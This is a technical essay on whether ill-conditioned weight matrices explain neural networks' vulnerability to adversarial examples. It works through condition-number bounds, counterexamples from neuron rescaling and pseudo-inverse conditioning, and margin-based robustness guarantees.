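# Whether ill-conditioned weight matrices make neural networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples

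## Adversarial examples, singular values and the 2018 hypothesis

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In the standard illustration, an image classifier labels a photograph of a pig as an airliner after someone adds noise too faint for a person to notice (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, 2018). Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in deep neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed adversarial images, photographed the prints with a phone, and found that a large fraction still fooled the classifier.

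Researchers still disagree about why neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples. In *Neural Networks in Adversarial Setting and Ill-Conditioned Weight Space*, Singh, Sinha and Krishnamurthy (2018) attributed part of this vulnerability to the weight matrices, the tables of learned numbers by which each layer multiplies its input. They suspected that these matrices are ill-conditioned, meaning that they stretch some input directions far more than others. This hypothesis is hard to make precise because a matrix can be ill-conditioned in more than one way.

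### Attacks and robust accuracy

A classifier turns an input x (for an image, a list of pixel values) into one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. An attacker looks for a perturbation δ, of size at most ε, that makes the margin negative when added to x. The most common size limit, written ℓ∞, allows no pixel to change by more than ε. The ℓ2 limit instead caps the Euclidean length of δ at ε.

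Random noise of this size seldom works, so attackers use the network's own gradients. The cheapest such attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. Training works by lowering a loss J, a number that measures how wrong the network is. FGSM asks which way each pixel would have to move to raise that loss, and moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction:

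x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here θ is the network's weights and y is the correct label. One of their networks was for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25, it misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images, at an average confidence of 97.6%.

FGSM takes one large step, but the gradient of the loss can change along the way. Kurakin and colleagues therefore introduced the basic iterative method (BIM), which takes repeated small steps and clips the image after each one so that no pixel differs from its original value by more than ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is essentially the same procedure, usually run from random starting points inside the allowed region. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard attack and also the core of adversarial training,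 a defence in which each training step attacks the current batch of images and then updates the weights on the attacked versions. Goodfellow and colleagues had already done this with FGSM, and it cut that 89.4% error rate to 17.9%.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack with a stated ε. It depends on the attack, so a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. The worst cases involve gradient masking, where the gradients fail to guide the attack to adversarial examples that still exist. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes one defended network whose scores were so large that the computed gradient rounded to zero at almost every pixel, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. Dividing all the scores by a constant made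 the attack work again without changing any of the network's decisions.

Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks: two self-tuning versions of PGD, a third gradient-based attack, and one that needs no gradients. They ran it on more than 50 published models, and for 13 of them it lowered robust accuracy by more than 10% from the figure in the original paper. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack as its common test. On its table for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, an ordinarily trained network classifies 94.78% of clean images correctly and 0.0% of attacked ones at ε = 8/255. The top model as of April 2026 reaches 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% on attacked ones. Bunzel (2026) calculated in *VanillaBench* that the 98 robust models in this category average 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy.

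### What a layer does to a perturbation

A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a fixed vector b, and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. (A convolutional layer, which slides small filters across an image, is also a matrix multiplication once one writes it out.) Before the nonlinear function, a perturbation has a very simple effect:

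W(x + δ) + b = (Wx + b) + Wδ

The output changes by exactly Wδ, whatever x is, so how much a perturbation of a given size can change the output depends on how much W can stretch a vector.

Take the 2×2 matrix diag(10, 1), which multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second alone. Apply it to every point of a circle of radius 1 and the result is an ellipse, reaching 10 units from the centre along one axis and 1 along the other. Those two stretching factors are the matrix's singular values. Every matrix has them: it takes some set of perpendicular input directions, stretches or shrinks each by its own factor, and rotates the result into place. The largest factor is σ_max and the smallest σ_min. The other quantities follow from these factors:

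- The spectral norm is σ_max, the most the matrix can stretch any vector. For diag(10, 1) it is 10.
- The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, which equals the square root of the sum of all squared singular values. Here that is √101, about 10.05.
- The condition number κ is σ_max divided by σ_min, again 10 here. For an invertible matrix it also equals the spectral norm of W times that of its inverse, which is how Singh and colleagues define it.
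- The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of output change to input change that it allows. For multiplication by diag(10, 1) it is 10.

For this matrix, three of the four equal 10, but only because the second entry is 1. Changing the entries makes them differ.

| Matrix | σ_max (Lipschitz constant) | σ_min | Frobenius norm | κ | Pseudo-inverse κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(10, 1) | 10 | 1 | 10.05 | 10 | 10 |
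| diag(1, 0.1) | 1 | 0.1 | 1.005 | 10 | 10 |
| diag(10, 10) | 10 | 10 | 14.14 | 1 | 1 |
| diag(1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | ∞ | 1 |

The matrix diag(10, 10) is perfectly conditioned but magnifies every perturbation tenfold, while diag(1, 0.1) is as ill-conditioned as the original matrix but magnifies nothing. An orthogonal matrix, which only rotates or reflects, also has κ = 1 because all its singular values equal 1. The last column gives the pseudo-inverse condition number, σ_max divided by the smallest *nonzero* singular value, which ignores any direction that the matrix sends to zero.

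The Lipschitz constant of a whole network is much harder to compute, but it is easy to bound from above. It is at most the product of the layers' spectral norms, provided the nonlinear functions do not magnify differences, which ReLU does not. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) sets out this standard result in a review of the field. For ten layers that each have a spectral norm of 2, the bound is 1,024. The true value can be far lower, because the direction one layer stretches most need not be the direction the next layer stretches most.

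### From linear behaviour to conditioning

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that linear behaviour is enough to produce adversarial examples when the input has many dimensions, whereas early guesses had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. If a unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average magnitude m, an attacker can increase the sum by ε·m·n by shifting each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. This increase grows with n even if the limit on each input's change stays the same.

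Suppose an attacker can change each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit by 0.1, and every weight has size 0.1. The aligned perturbation shifts the sum by 0.1 × 0.1 × 784 = 7.84. Random noise of the same size, which moves each pixel up or down by 0.1, typically shifts the sum by only about 0.28 because most of the contributions cancel.

Singh and colleagues present their work as building on this explanation. They reason that if the problem lies in the linear part of the computation, that part should be kept well-conditioned. Their hypothesis is that ill-conditioning in the learned weights is "one of the contributing factors" that make a network easy to fool. They posted the paper in January 2018, and a workshop version appeared the same year at ECML PKDD, a European machine-learning conference. In support, they offered a textbook inequality and experiments on two small image datasets. The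 inequality says that the relative change in a layer's output is at most κ times the relative change in its input. The experiments used an orthogonality penalty, a training term that pushes WᵀW towards the identity matrix and so all singular values towards 1. The paper came two years before AutoAttack, and its attacks were FGSM, a randomised variant of it, BIM, and FGSM examples transferred from a substitute network.

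Goodfellow's argument, however, depends on linearity, not ill-conditioning. The weights of the single unit above form a matrix with one row and one nonzero singular value, so its pseudo-inverse condition number is 1, the best possible. The unit is still easy to fool. Its spectral norm and the Euclidean length of the perturbation are both 2.8, and their product accounts for the entire 7.84.

Singh and colleagues note that a matrix is ill-conditioned if σ_max is high, σ_min is low, or both. A high σ_max lets a small perturbation cause a large change, as in an ordinary adversarial example. A low σ_min by itself does something close to the opposite, because large changes to the input barely affect the output. They used this to make visibly altered digits that a network still labelled as before, which is a different kind of failure. A low σ_min can contribute to ordinary adversarial examples only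 by weakening the signal. For example, if the weight matrix is diag(10, 1), the input (0, 1) keeps its length while the perturbation (0.1, 0) grows tenfold. The perturbation starts at a tenth of the input's length and ends up equally long. How often real images lie along a layer's weak directions like this is an empirical question.

The linear premise has also had a rougher time since 2014. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) could still describe it as generally accepted, while proposing an alternative. Three years later came a direct test. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is exactly linear within each, so a strictly linear account predicts that an image and its FGSM counterpart share a region. In the experiments of *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) they did not, and the FGSM direction crossed more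 regions than random directions did. The paper treats this as a falsification of the linear explanation. That seems too strong, since a network can cross many boundaries between regions while its scores move in something close to a straight line, and an attack derived from the linear picture does work. But it does weaken any inference from the matrices alone to the whole network. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) goes further in that direction: it splits a network into a linear part and a sum of rank-one terms, and holds that instability can arise even when the linear part is well-conditioned. ("Well-conditioned" there means that perturbations come out about as large as they went in, which is a statement about stretching and not about κ. The word slides like this fairly often.)

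### Three claims under one hypothesis

"Ill-conditioning contributes to vulnerability" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for the others.

It can mean that a large condition number is itself a cause of vulnerability, so that lowering κ while holding σ_max and the margins fixed would raise robust accuracy. *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) still uses this claim. It bounds a network's relative sensitivity by a product of the condition numbers of its layers and activation functions, and adds a training term to lower the layers' condition numbers. One attraction of κ is that it ignores scale. If a network's last layer is multiplied by 10, biases included, the layer's spectral norm and every margin grow tenfold, but no decision changes on any input. A measure of robustness should therefore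 stay the same, as the condition number does.

It can instead mean that κ is only correlated with the real cause, for which the obvious candidate is σ_max relative to the margin. In that case, raising σ_min would lower κ without making the network more robust. This view predates the hypothesis. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues explained instability by each layer's largest singular value and suggested penalising the resulting Lipschitz bounds. *Parseval Networks* (2017) analysed robustness through the same quantity and warned that a network's Lipschitz constant can grow exponentially with depth. According to *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers have mostly focused on constraining large singular values and have paid comparatively little attention to the directions associated with the smallest ones. The contribution of σ_min to κ's effect has therefore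 been tested much less.

Alternatively, the condition number may matter only in unusual networks. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* that it matters in heavily pruned ones, where engineers have set most of the weights to zero to save memory and computation. They argue that moderate pruning helps because it lowers the Lipschitz constant, but extreme pruning raises κ until it becomes the main limit on robustness. They point out that pruning can empty a whole row or column of a matrix, which makes its condition number infinite. Under the pseudo-inverse definition, which the 2025 work on low-rank compression uses, the emptied row or column does not count, so the same matrix may be well-conditioned.

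## What the condition number bound proves about a layer and a network

The theoretical support for the 2018 hypothesis is a single inequality. For an invertible weight matrix W (one that is square and sends no direction to zero) it is correct, and the proof is short. Double bars stand for Euclidean length. No matrix stretches a vector by more than its largest singular value, so a perturbation δ leaves the layer with length

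‖Wδ‖ ≤ σ_max · ‖δ‖

W also multiplies the length of every vector by at least its smallest singular value, so the input x leaves with length

‖Wx‖ ≥ σ_min · ‖x‖

Dividing one line by the other gives

‖Wδ‖ / ‖Wx‖ ≤ κ(W) · ‖δ‖ / ‖x‖

The left side is the relative change in the layer's output, and the right side is κ times the relative change in its input. With κ = 10, a 1% change in the input changes the output by at most 10%. Singh and colleagues derive this bound less directly, by starting from the textbook bound for solving a linear system Ax = b and then replacing A with its inverse, which has the same condition number.

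No constant smaller than κ would make the bound hold for every input. For example, W = diag(10, 1) has κ = 10, and adding δ = (0.01, 0) to x = (0, 1) changes the input by 1% and the output by 10%.

The bound also keeps κ's advantage over the spectral norm, because a uniform change of scale does not affect it. *An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) points out that a layer's norm limits how much the layer amplifies a perturbation, but that this limit means little without the size of the data, because the layer may shrink every input too. For a square layer with κ = 1, a 1% change in the input produces exactly a 1% change in the output, which a small spectral norm does not guarantee.

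The bound applies to Wx, but the layer computes Wx + b, and the bias b can cancel most of Wx without reducing the perturbation. For example, let W be the identity matrix, x = (1, 0) and b = (−0.99, 0). The layer's output is (0.01, 0), and adding δ = (0.01, 0) to the input doubles the output. A 1% change in the input has caused a 100% change in the output, even though κ = 1. A common fix is to treat b as an extra column of W and append a constant 1 to every input, as El arar, Filip and colleagues (2025) do in *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference*, an analysis of rounding errors. But if W is square, the extended matrix is not, so the proof above does not cover it.

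### Whether the worst case occurs

κ(W) is a worst case over all inputs. For one particular input x, the largest possible ratio of relative output change to relative input change is

κ(x) = σ_max · ‖x‖ / ‖Wx‖

This formula is exact. In the lecture notes *A Course on Numerical Linear Algebra*, Bilman derives the κ(W) bound from it and states that the two are equal when x lies along the direction that the matrix stretches least. For diag(10, 1), κ(x) is 10 at x = (0, 1), about 1.4 at (1, 1), and 1 at (1, 0).

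The gap between κ and κ(x) can be very large in high dimensions. For example, a 256×256 matrix with 255 singular values equal to 1 and one equal to 0.001 has a condition number of 1,000, but κ(x) is typically about 1.002 for an input pointing in a random direction. κ(x) reaches 10 only if the input's component along the direction with singular value 0.001 is 99.5% of its length. Raising that singular value to 1 would cut κ from 1,000 to 1 but barely change κ(x) for almost every input.

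The bound reaches its worst case when δ lies along the direction that W stretches most (σ_max) and x lies along the direction that W stretches least (σ_min). The first condition is realistic because an attacker chooses δ, but the second is less so because the attacker has to take x more or less as it comes.

*What Is a Condition Number?* (2020) explains that a condition number belongs to a problem together with its data, and that κ(A) is strictly the condition number for *inverting* A. It adds that a small change in the input of an ill-conditioned function can produce a large change in the output, but does not always do so. The textbook *Numerical Matrix Analysis* interprets 1/κ geometrically as the relative distance from the matrix to the nearest singular one. A large κ therefore means that W is close to a matrix that maps some direction to zero. This makes it hard to recover x from Wx,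 but a classifier does not need to recover x.

Bilman's notes show how loose the bound can be for the related problem of solving a linear system, using a 6×6 matrix with a condition number of about 51 million. Over eight random perturbations, the actual error was between 0.2% and 12% of the bound. An attacker would do better than random perturbations but could not choose x.

For an invertible weight matrix W, limiting κ(W) lowers the upper bound on a layer's response to a perturbation, as Feng and colleagues write. Their conclusion that reducing κ thus promotes robustness doesn't follow, because the bound can fall without changing a response that was already well below it. For example, changing diag(10, 1) to diag(10, 5) reduces κ from 10 to 2 but leaves the response to an input along the first axis unchanged.

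At the perturbation sizes used in MNIST experiments, the bound also rules out very little unless the layer is very well-conditioned. An attack that moves all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1 has a Euclidean length of 2.8, while a typical digit, with pixel values between 0 and 1, has a length of about 9. The relative input change is therefore roughly 30%, and once κ exceeds about 3, the bound permits the output to change by more than 100%.

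### From one layer to a network

Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Low-Rank Training via Approximate Orthonormal Constraints*, extended the argument to whole networks, as the justification for a method of training compressed ones. They work with the relative sensitivity of a function f at an input x:

cond(f; x) = the largest value of (‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖) ÷ (‖δ‖ / ‖x‖), in the limit of very small δ

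If f is differentiable, this equals ‖J(x)‖ · ‖x‖ / ‖f(x)‖, where J(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. For a linear layer, the Jacobian is W, so the formula reduces to the κ(x) above. The worst case over all nonzero inputs is cond(f).

Their Proposition 1 concerns a network of L layers without biases, each of which multiplies by a matrix Wᵢ and then applies an activation φᵢ (a nonlinear function such as ReLU). It states that

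cond(f) ≤ [cond(φ₁) · … · cond(φ_L)] × [κ(W₁) · … · κ(W_L)]

The proof rests on a simple observation about two functions in a row. Let the first turn x into h, and the second turn h into y. Then

(relative change in y ÷ relative change in x) = (relative change in y ÷ relative change in h) × (relative change in h ÷ relative change in x)

Each factor on the right is at most the condition number of the corresponding function, so the sensitivity of the composition is at most the product of the two condition numbers. Repeating the argument one function at a time extends the bound to any depth. *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks* uses this product bound to motivate its penalty on κ, and states it for square weight matrices and perturbations of any size.

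This reasoning is sound, but it multiplies worst cases that may never coincide. Let one linear layer be diag(10, 1) and the next diag(1, 10). Each has κ = 10, so the bound is 100. Together they multiply every vector by 10, so the condition number of the pair is 1. The bound gets looser with depth. Ten well-conditioned layers with κ = 2 each give a product of 1,024, which guarantees a relative output change below 100% only for relative input changes under about 0.1%.

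Savostianova and colleagues conclude that to reduce cond(f) "it is enough to reduce the conditioning of all its weights". Strictly, this reduces only an upper bound on cond(f). The bound is loose, but that could be forgiven, since the product of spectral norms is loose in much the same way. The more serious problem is that, for the networks people train in practice, some factors in the bound are too small, so the inequality can be false.

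### Directions that a layer ignores

Most weight matrices are not square and have no inverse. Savostianova and colleagues therefore use the pseudo-inverse condition number, which skips zero singular values, and they state that this number equals cond(f) for a linear function f(x) = Ax. The equality holds exactly when A sends no nonzero vector to zero, and a matrix with one row shows why.

Let W = [1 0], which passes on the first coordinate and discards the second. Its only nonzero singular value is 1, so its pseudo-inverse condition number is 1, the best possible. Now take x = (0.01, 1) and δ = (0.01, 0). The perturbation is about 1% of the input's length, but the output goes from 0.01 to 0.02, a change of 100%. Moving the first coordinate of x closer to zero makes the ratio of relative output change to relative input change arbitrarily large, so cond(f) is infinite.

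The proof fails at the step ‖Wx‖ ≥ σ_min · ‖x‖ if σ_min means the smallest nonzero singular value, because the inequality is false for any input that lies mostly in directions that W discards. Bilman's notes state the pseudo-inverse version only for full-rank matrices with at least as many rows as columns, which discard no directions. The same lecture gives subtracting two nearly equal numbers as a classic example of an ill-conditioned problem. The matrix for subtraction is [1 −1]. Its pseudo-inverse condition number is 1, but its relative sensitivity at x = (1, 0.99) is about 199. A neuron that responds to the difference between neighbouring pixels, such as an edge detector, performs this subtraction.

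A correct version is easy to write down. Call x_W the part of x that is perpendicular to every direction the layer ignores, and write κ⁺ for the pseudo-inverse condition number. Then

‖Wδ‖ / ‖Wx‖ ≤ κ⁺(W) · (‖x‖ / ‖x_W‖) · ‖δ‖ / ‖x‖

The extra factor is the length of the input divided by the length of the part that affects the layer's output. In the example it is 100. It depends on the data as well as on W, so a penalty on the singular values alone cannot control it.

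Layers that discard some directions of their input are typical. The fully connected network in the 2018 experiments has a first layer that maps 784 pixels to 256 units, so at least 528 independent directions in the space of images have no effect on its output, and the W⁻¹ in the paper's derivation does not exist. Singh and colleagues still report finite condition numbers for this network, presumably by dividing the largest of the 256 singular values by the smallest. The last layer of a ten-class classifier, which maps 256 units to ten scores, discards a larger share of its input directions, at least 246 of 256. A low-rank layer with n inputs and rank r, the kind that Savostianova and colleagues set out to protect, discards n − r directions by design, even if its matrix is square.

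If the 256 dimensions that the first layer responds to were random with respect to the images, they would hold about √(256/784), or 57%, of a typical image's length, and the extra factor would be about 1.75. The same calculation for the last layer gives 20% and a factor of 5. Trained weights are not random, so these figures are only rough guides, but they suggest that the error is moderate for a typical input. The guarantee is lost, however, because the worst case over all inputs no longer has a finite limit.

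For a convolutional layer, Singh and colleagues write each filter's weights as a row or column of a matrix and take that matrix's condition number. In their second convolutional layer, 64 filters each read a 5×5 patch with 32 channels, so the matrix is 800 by 64. The matrix describes the filters' effect on one patch, but the layer applies them to overlapping patches across the image, and the condition number of that whole operation can be very different. For example, a filter that adds each value in a row to its right-hand neighbour has the matrix [1 1], whose pseudo-inverse condition number is 1. Applied along a uniform row, the filter doubles every value, but along a row that alternates between 1 and −1 it outputs zero. A nearly alternating row therefore gives a weak output, and adding a small constant to every input value can easily change that output by more than its original size.

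### Activations

Proposition 1 also requires a condition number for each activation. Savostianova and colleagues argue that one can calculate it for a single number, since an activation acts on each entry separately. Their main example is LeakyReLU, which keeps positive numbers and multiplies negative ones by a small slope, such as 0.01. A 1% change in any nonzero input produces a 1% change in the output, so they assign LeakyReLU a condition number of 1.

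But a layer outputs many numbers at once, and the rest of the proposition compares the lengths of whole vectors. Take x = (−1, 0.01) and δ = (0, 0.01):

- The input has length 1.00005 and changes by 0.01, or about 1%.
- LeakyReLU turns x into (−0.01, 0.01), which has length 0.0141.
- It turns x + δ into (−0.01, 0.02), so the output changes by 0.01, or about 71%.

The ratio is about 71 rather than 1 because the activation shrinks the large negative entry, which supplied nearly all of the input's length, but leaves the small positive entry and its perturbation unchanged. With slope 0.01, the ratio can approach 100, the reciprocal of the slope. Correcting the constant in the proposition would multiply the bound for a ten-layer network by 100¹⁰.

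No finite constant limits how much ReLU can amplify a relative change. ReLU turns (−1, 0.01) into (0, 0.01), so adding 0.01 to the second entry doubles the output while changing the input by only about 1% of its length. The ratio between these relative changes grows without limit as the second entry shrinks. The paper's list of suitable activations omits ReLU but includes tanh, with a constant of 1. Tanh has the same problem because it maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. It turns (100, 0.01) into roughly (1, 0.01), so a change of 0.01 in the second entry is 0.01% of the input's length but 1% of the output's.

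For three other activations (the logistic sigmoid, softplus and SiLU), the calculation fails even for some single-number inputs. The finite values assume nonnegative inputs, but a hidden unit receives a weighted sum, which can be negative. At an input of −10, the sigmoid's relative sensitivity is about 10, and it grows in proportion to the input's magnitude as the input becomes more negative.

These calculations with single numbers belong to a different but legitimate theory. El arar and colleagues analyse networks component by component, measuring how much each number changes relative to its own size rather than to the length of the vector. By that measure, the LeakyReLU example doesn't amplify the change, since the second entry doubles in both the input and the output. ReLU doesn't amplify relative changes either, unless a perturbation is large enough to carry a negative input past zero.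 In that case its condition number is infinite, which the paper calls "largely an artifact of considering relative perturbations".

A componentwise theory needs a componentwise number for the weights as well. For a neuron with weights w₁, …, w_n, El arar and colleagues use

(|w₁x₁| + … + |w_n x_n|) / |w₁x₁ + … + w_n x_n|

which is large when positive and negative terms nearly cancel. κ(W) places no limit on it. The orthogonal matrix that rotates the plane by 45 degrees has κ = 1, but its first output is proportional to x₁ − x₂, and at x = (1, 0.99) this ratio is 199. So Proposition 1 multiplies activation figures from the componentwise theory by matrix figures from the whole-vector theory, and the product bounds neither kind of change.

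Componentwise analysis has been applied to neural networks, but it does not suit every attack. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025) derives componentwise condition numbers for a language model's ReLU-like layers, though its theorem covers ReLU itself only if no unit receives an input of exactly zero. In *Adversarial Ink*, Beerens and Higham (2023) study attacks that change each pixel in proportion to its own value, so the blank background of a handwritten digit stays blank and only the ink varies. They also study the network's matching condition number as an indicator of its vulnerability. This is a sensible model of uneven ink but a poor model of FGSM, which can change a pixel from 0 to 0.1, an infinite relative change.

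### Rescaling neurons

The remaining difficulty has nothing to do with how one defines κ for awkward matrices. It arises with small, square, invertible ones.

For any positive c, ReLU(c·z) = c·ReLU(z). Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 1,000 therefore multiplies its output by 1,000. Dividing its outgoing weights by 1,000 cancels the change, so the network computes the same function. More generally, for any positive diagonal matrix D, replacing W₁ with DW₁, the bias b₁ with Db₁, and W₂ with W₂D⁻¹ changes no output on any input.

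In the simplest case, W₁ and W₂ are both the identity matrix and there are no biases. With D = diag(1000, 1), the layers become diag(1000, 1) and diag(0.001, 1).

| Network | W₁ | W₂ | κ of W₁, W₂ | σ_max of W₁, W₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two neurons | I | I | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| The same function, rescaled | diag(1000, 1) | diag(0.001, 1) | 1000, 1000 | 1000, 1 |
| Three neurons | diag(1, 0.1, 0.1) | diag(1, 0.1, 0.1) | 10, 10 | 1, 1 |
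| The same function, rescaled | diag(1, 0.01, 1) | diag(1, 1, 0.01) | 100, 100 | 1, 1 |

Both condition numbers of the two-neuron network rise from 1 to 1,000, and their product rises from 1 to a million. The network's scores, gradients and adversarial examples stay the same, and so does its robust accuracy under every attack. Reversing the rescaling brings κ back down to 1 in both layers but makes the network no harder to fool.

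In this example, the product of the spectral norms also rises from 1 to 1,000, so someone who believes that σ_max is the real cause might say the example cannot isolate κ's effect. The three-neuron network avoids this problem. Rescaling it with D = diag(1, 0.1, 10) raises both condition numbers tenfold but leaves both spectral norms at 1 and does not change the function or its margins. The strongest reading of the 2018 hypothesis, that lowering κ at fixed σ_max and fixed margins raises robust accuracy, therefore cannot be true of ReLU networks in general. It could still hold as a tendency among trained networks, where nobody rescales neurons on purpose.

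Rescaling cannot remove every large κ. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1.001) has a condition number of about 4,000 because its two neurons compute nearly the same thing, and no choice of D makes them less alike. κ does not distinguish this kind of redundancy from arbitrary differences in the neurons' units. The componentwise ratio of El arar and colleagues does, because rescaling a neuron multiplies the ratio's numerator and denominator by the same amount and leaves the ratio unchanged. Numerical analysts have long known of the issue. In the comments on *What Is a Condition Number?*, a reader points out that a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 10⁻¹⁰ has κ = 10¹⁰, although this greatly overestimates the error in solving the corresponding equations. The reply refers the reader to componentwise condition numbers.

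Even when computed exactly, relative sensitivity can change while a network's adversarial examples stay the same, because it depends on the length of the score vector. Suppose a two-class network gives an image the scores 2 and 1. Adding 1,000 to both output biases makes the scores 1,002 and 1,001. The network still predicts the same class for every input, so its adversarial examples are the same. But the score vector is now about 630 times longer, so the relative sensitivity at that image is about 630 times smaller. An attacker has to overcome the margin between the scores, which is 1 in both cases.

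## How singular values affect the distance to a decision boundary

An attack succeeds when it pushes an input across a decision boundary, the surface where the correct class's score ties with a rival's. What matters is therefore the distance from the input to the nearest such surface, which can be tiny even in a network that barely reacts to most perturbations. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, trained networks to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart and found adversarial perturbations for about 90% of the test images. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each vulnerable image, up to five times as long as the adversarial one. Only 2.57% of those images changed class even once. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a random perturbation typically puts only about 1/55 of its length into any one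 direction, including the one that leads to the boundary. (At up to ten times the length, 40.57% of the images changed class. With a flat boundary almost none would have, so either the boundary curves or the attack had missed a closer part of it.)

### The margin guarantee

A short calculation gives a lower limit on the distance to the boundary. Let c be the correct class, j any other class, and g_j the difference between their scores:

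g_j(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x)

The network prefers c to j as long as g_j is positive. If g_j has Lipschitz constant L_j, a perturbation δ can lower it by at most L_j · ‖δ‖:

g_j(x + δ) ≥ g_j(x) − L_j · ‖δ‖

The right side is positive when ‖δ‖ is less than g_j(x) / L_j, so no perturbation shorter than the smallest such ratio over all rival classes can change the predicted class.

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) gives a version that is easier to compute, which divides the margin by √2 · L, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the whole vector of scores. The √2 is needed because two scores can move in opposite directions, so moving the score vector by a distance of 1 can change the gap between two of its entries by as much as √2.

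σ_min does not appear in the guarantee. If one bounds L by the product of the layers' spectral norms, the only singular value that enters from each layer is its largest. Raising σ_min while σ_max stays the same can then improve the guarantee only by enlarging the margin.

The guarantee is only a lower bound on the distance, so a small ratio does not prove that an adversarial example is close. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated how loose the bound was for an ordinarily trained network. Using the layer-by-layer bound instead of the network's actual Lipschitz constant made the guaranteed distance 39.9 times smaller. Using the constant for all inputs instead of the one near a particular image made it another 1.13 times smaller. Without these two losses, the guaranteed distance would still have been 1.82 times smaller than the smallest adversarial perturbation found by DeepFool, an attack that searches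 for the nearest boundary.

The last two factors multiply to about 2, so in this network the margin divided by the actual Lipschitz constant was within a factor of about two of the distance an attacker needed. This is good evidence for using the ratio to estimate that distance, though it comes from one network, and the Lipschitz constants were estimated from the largest gradients the researchers found. It is much weaker evidence for using the σ_max of individual layers, because most of the slack came from multiplying the layers' bounds together.

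### A signal in a weak direction

The best argument for κ concerns the signal that a layer passes on. Suppose that the useful part of the input lies along the direction the layer amplifies least, while the attacker uses the direction it amplifies most. Before the layer, the ratio of signal to perturbation is ‖x‖/ε. After it, the ratio is

σ_min · ‖x‖ / (σ_max · ε) = ‖x‖ / (κε)

Here σ_min does matter, because halving it halves the ratio even if σ_max stays the same.

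In a two-class example, let the scores be Wx, where w₁ and w₂ are the rows of W. The boundary is the line where the two scores are equal, and its distance from x is the score difference divided by ‖w₁ − w₂‖. For W = diag(10, 1), ‖w₁ − w₂‖ is √101, or about 10.05. The point (1, 0) has a score difference of 10, so it is 0.995 from the boundary, while the point (0, 1) has a score difference of 1 and is 0.0995 away.

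| Scores | σ_max | κ | Distance from (1, 0) | Distance from (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(10, 1) | 10 | 10 | 0.995 | 0.0995 |
| diag(1, 0.1) | 1 | 10 | 0.995 | 0.0995 |
| Identity | 1 | 1 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| diag(10, 1), then diag(0.1, 1) | 1 (combined) | 1 (combined) | 0.707 | 0.707 |

The ill-conditioned matrices bring the boundary seven times closer to (0, 1) than the identity does, and move it further from (1, 0). σ_max alone doesn't explain this, since it equals 1 for both diag(1, 0.1) and the identity. The margin guarantee can explain it, because diag(1, 0.1) reduces the margin at (0, 1) to 0.1.

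But κ does not determine the distance either. Let W have the rows (7.07, 0.707) and (7.07, −0.707). Its singular values are again 10 and 1, and (0, 1) again lies along the weak direction. The first coordinate now raises both scores equally, so it cancels out of their difference. The boundary is the horizontal axis, and (0, 1) is at distance 1 from it, farther than when W is the identity. A weakly amplified signal is a problem only if the score difference also depends on the strongly amplified direction.

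Ordinary training can produce that combination. Suppose all the training examples lie at (0, 1) or (0, −1), one class at each point. The horizontal axis and the steep boundary of diag(10, 1) both separate the classes with perfect accuracy because the data do not vary along the first coordinate, but the steep boundary passes within 0.0995 of every example. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* shows that when the data have directions of low variance, tilting a boundary can create adversarial examples of any strength with little or no change in performance.

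*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) contains a theorem that looks like direct support for κ. It concerns two classes whose data form Gaussian clouds with different centres and the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely the data spread in each direction. A model fitted to such data measures distances in units of that spread, so it is most sensitive where the data vary least. If an attacker pays a penalty C for the size of the perturbation, the attack raises the model's loss by the sum, over the variances s along Σ's principal directions, of

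(Cs / (Cs − 1))² − 1

For a fixed total variance, this sum is smallest when all the variances are equal, so that Σ has a condition number of 1. With C = 10, for example, the loss increases by 0.47 when the variances are 1 and 1, and by 3.12 when they are 1.8 and 0.2.

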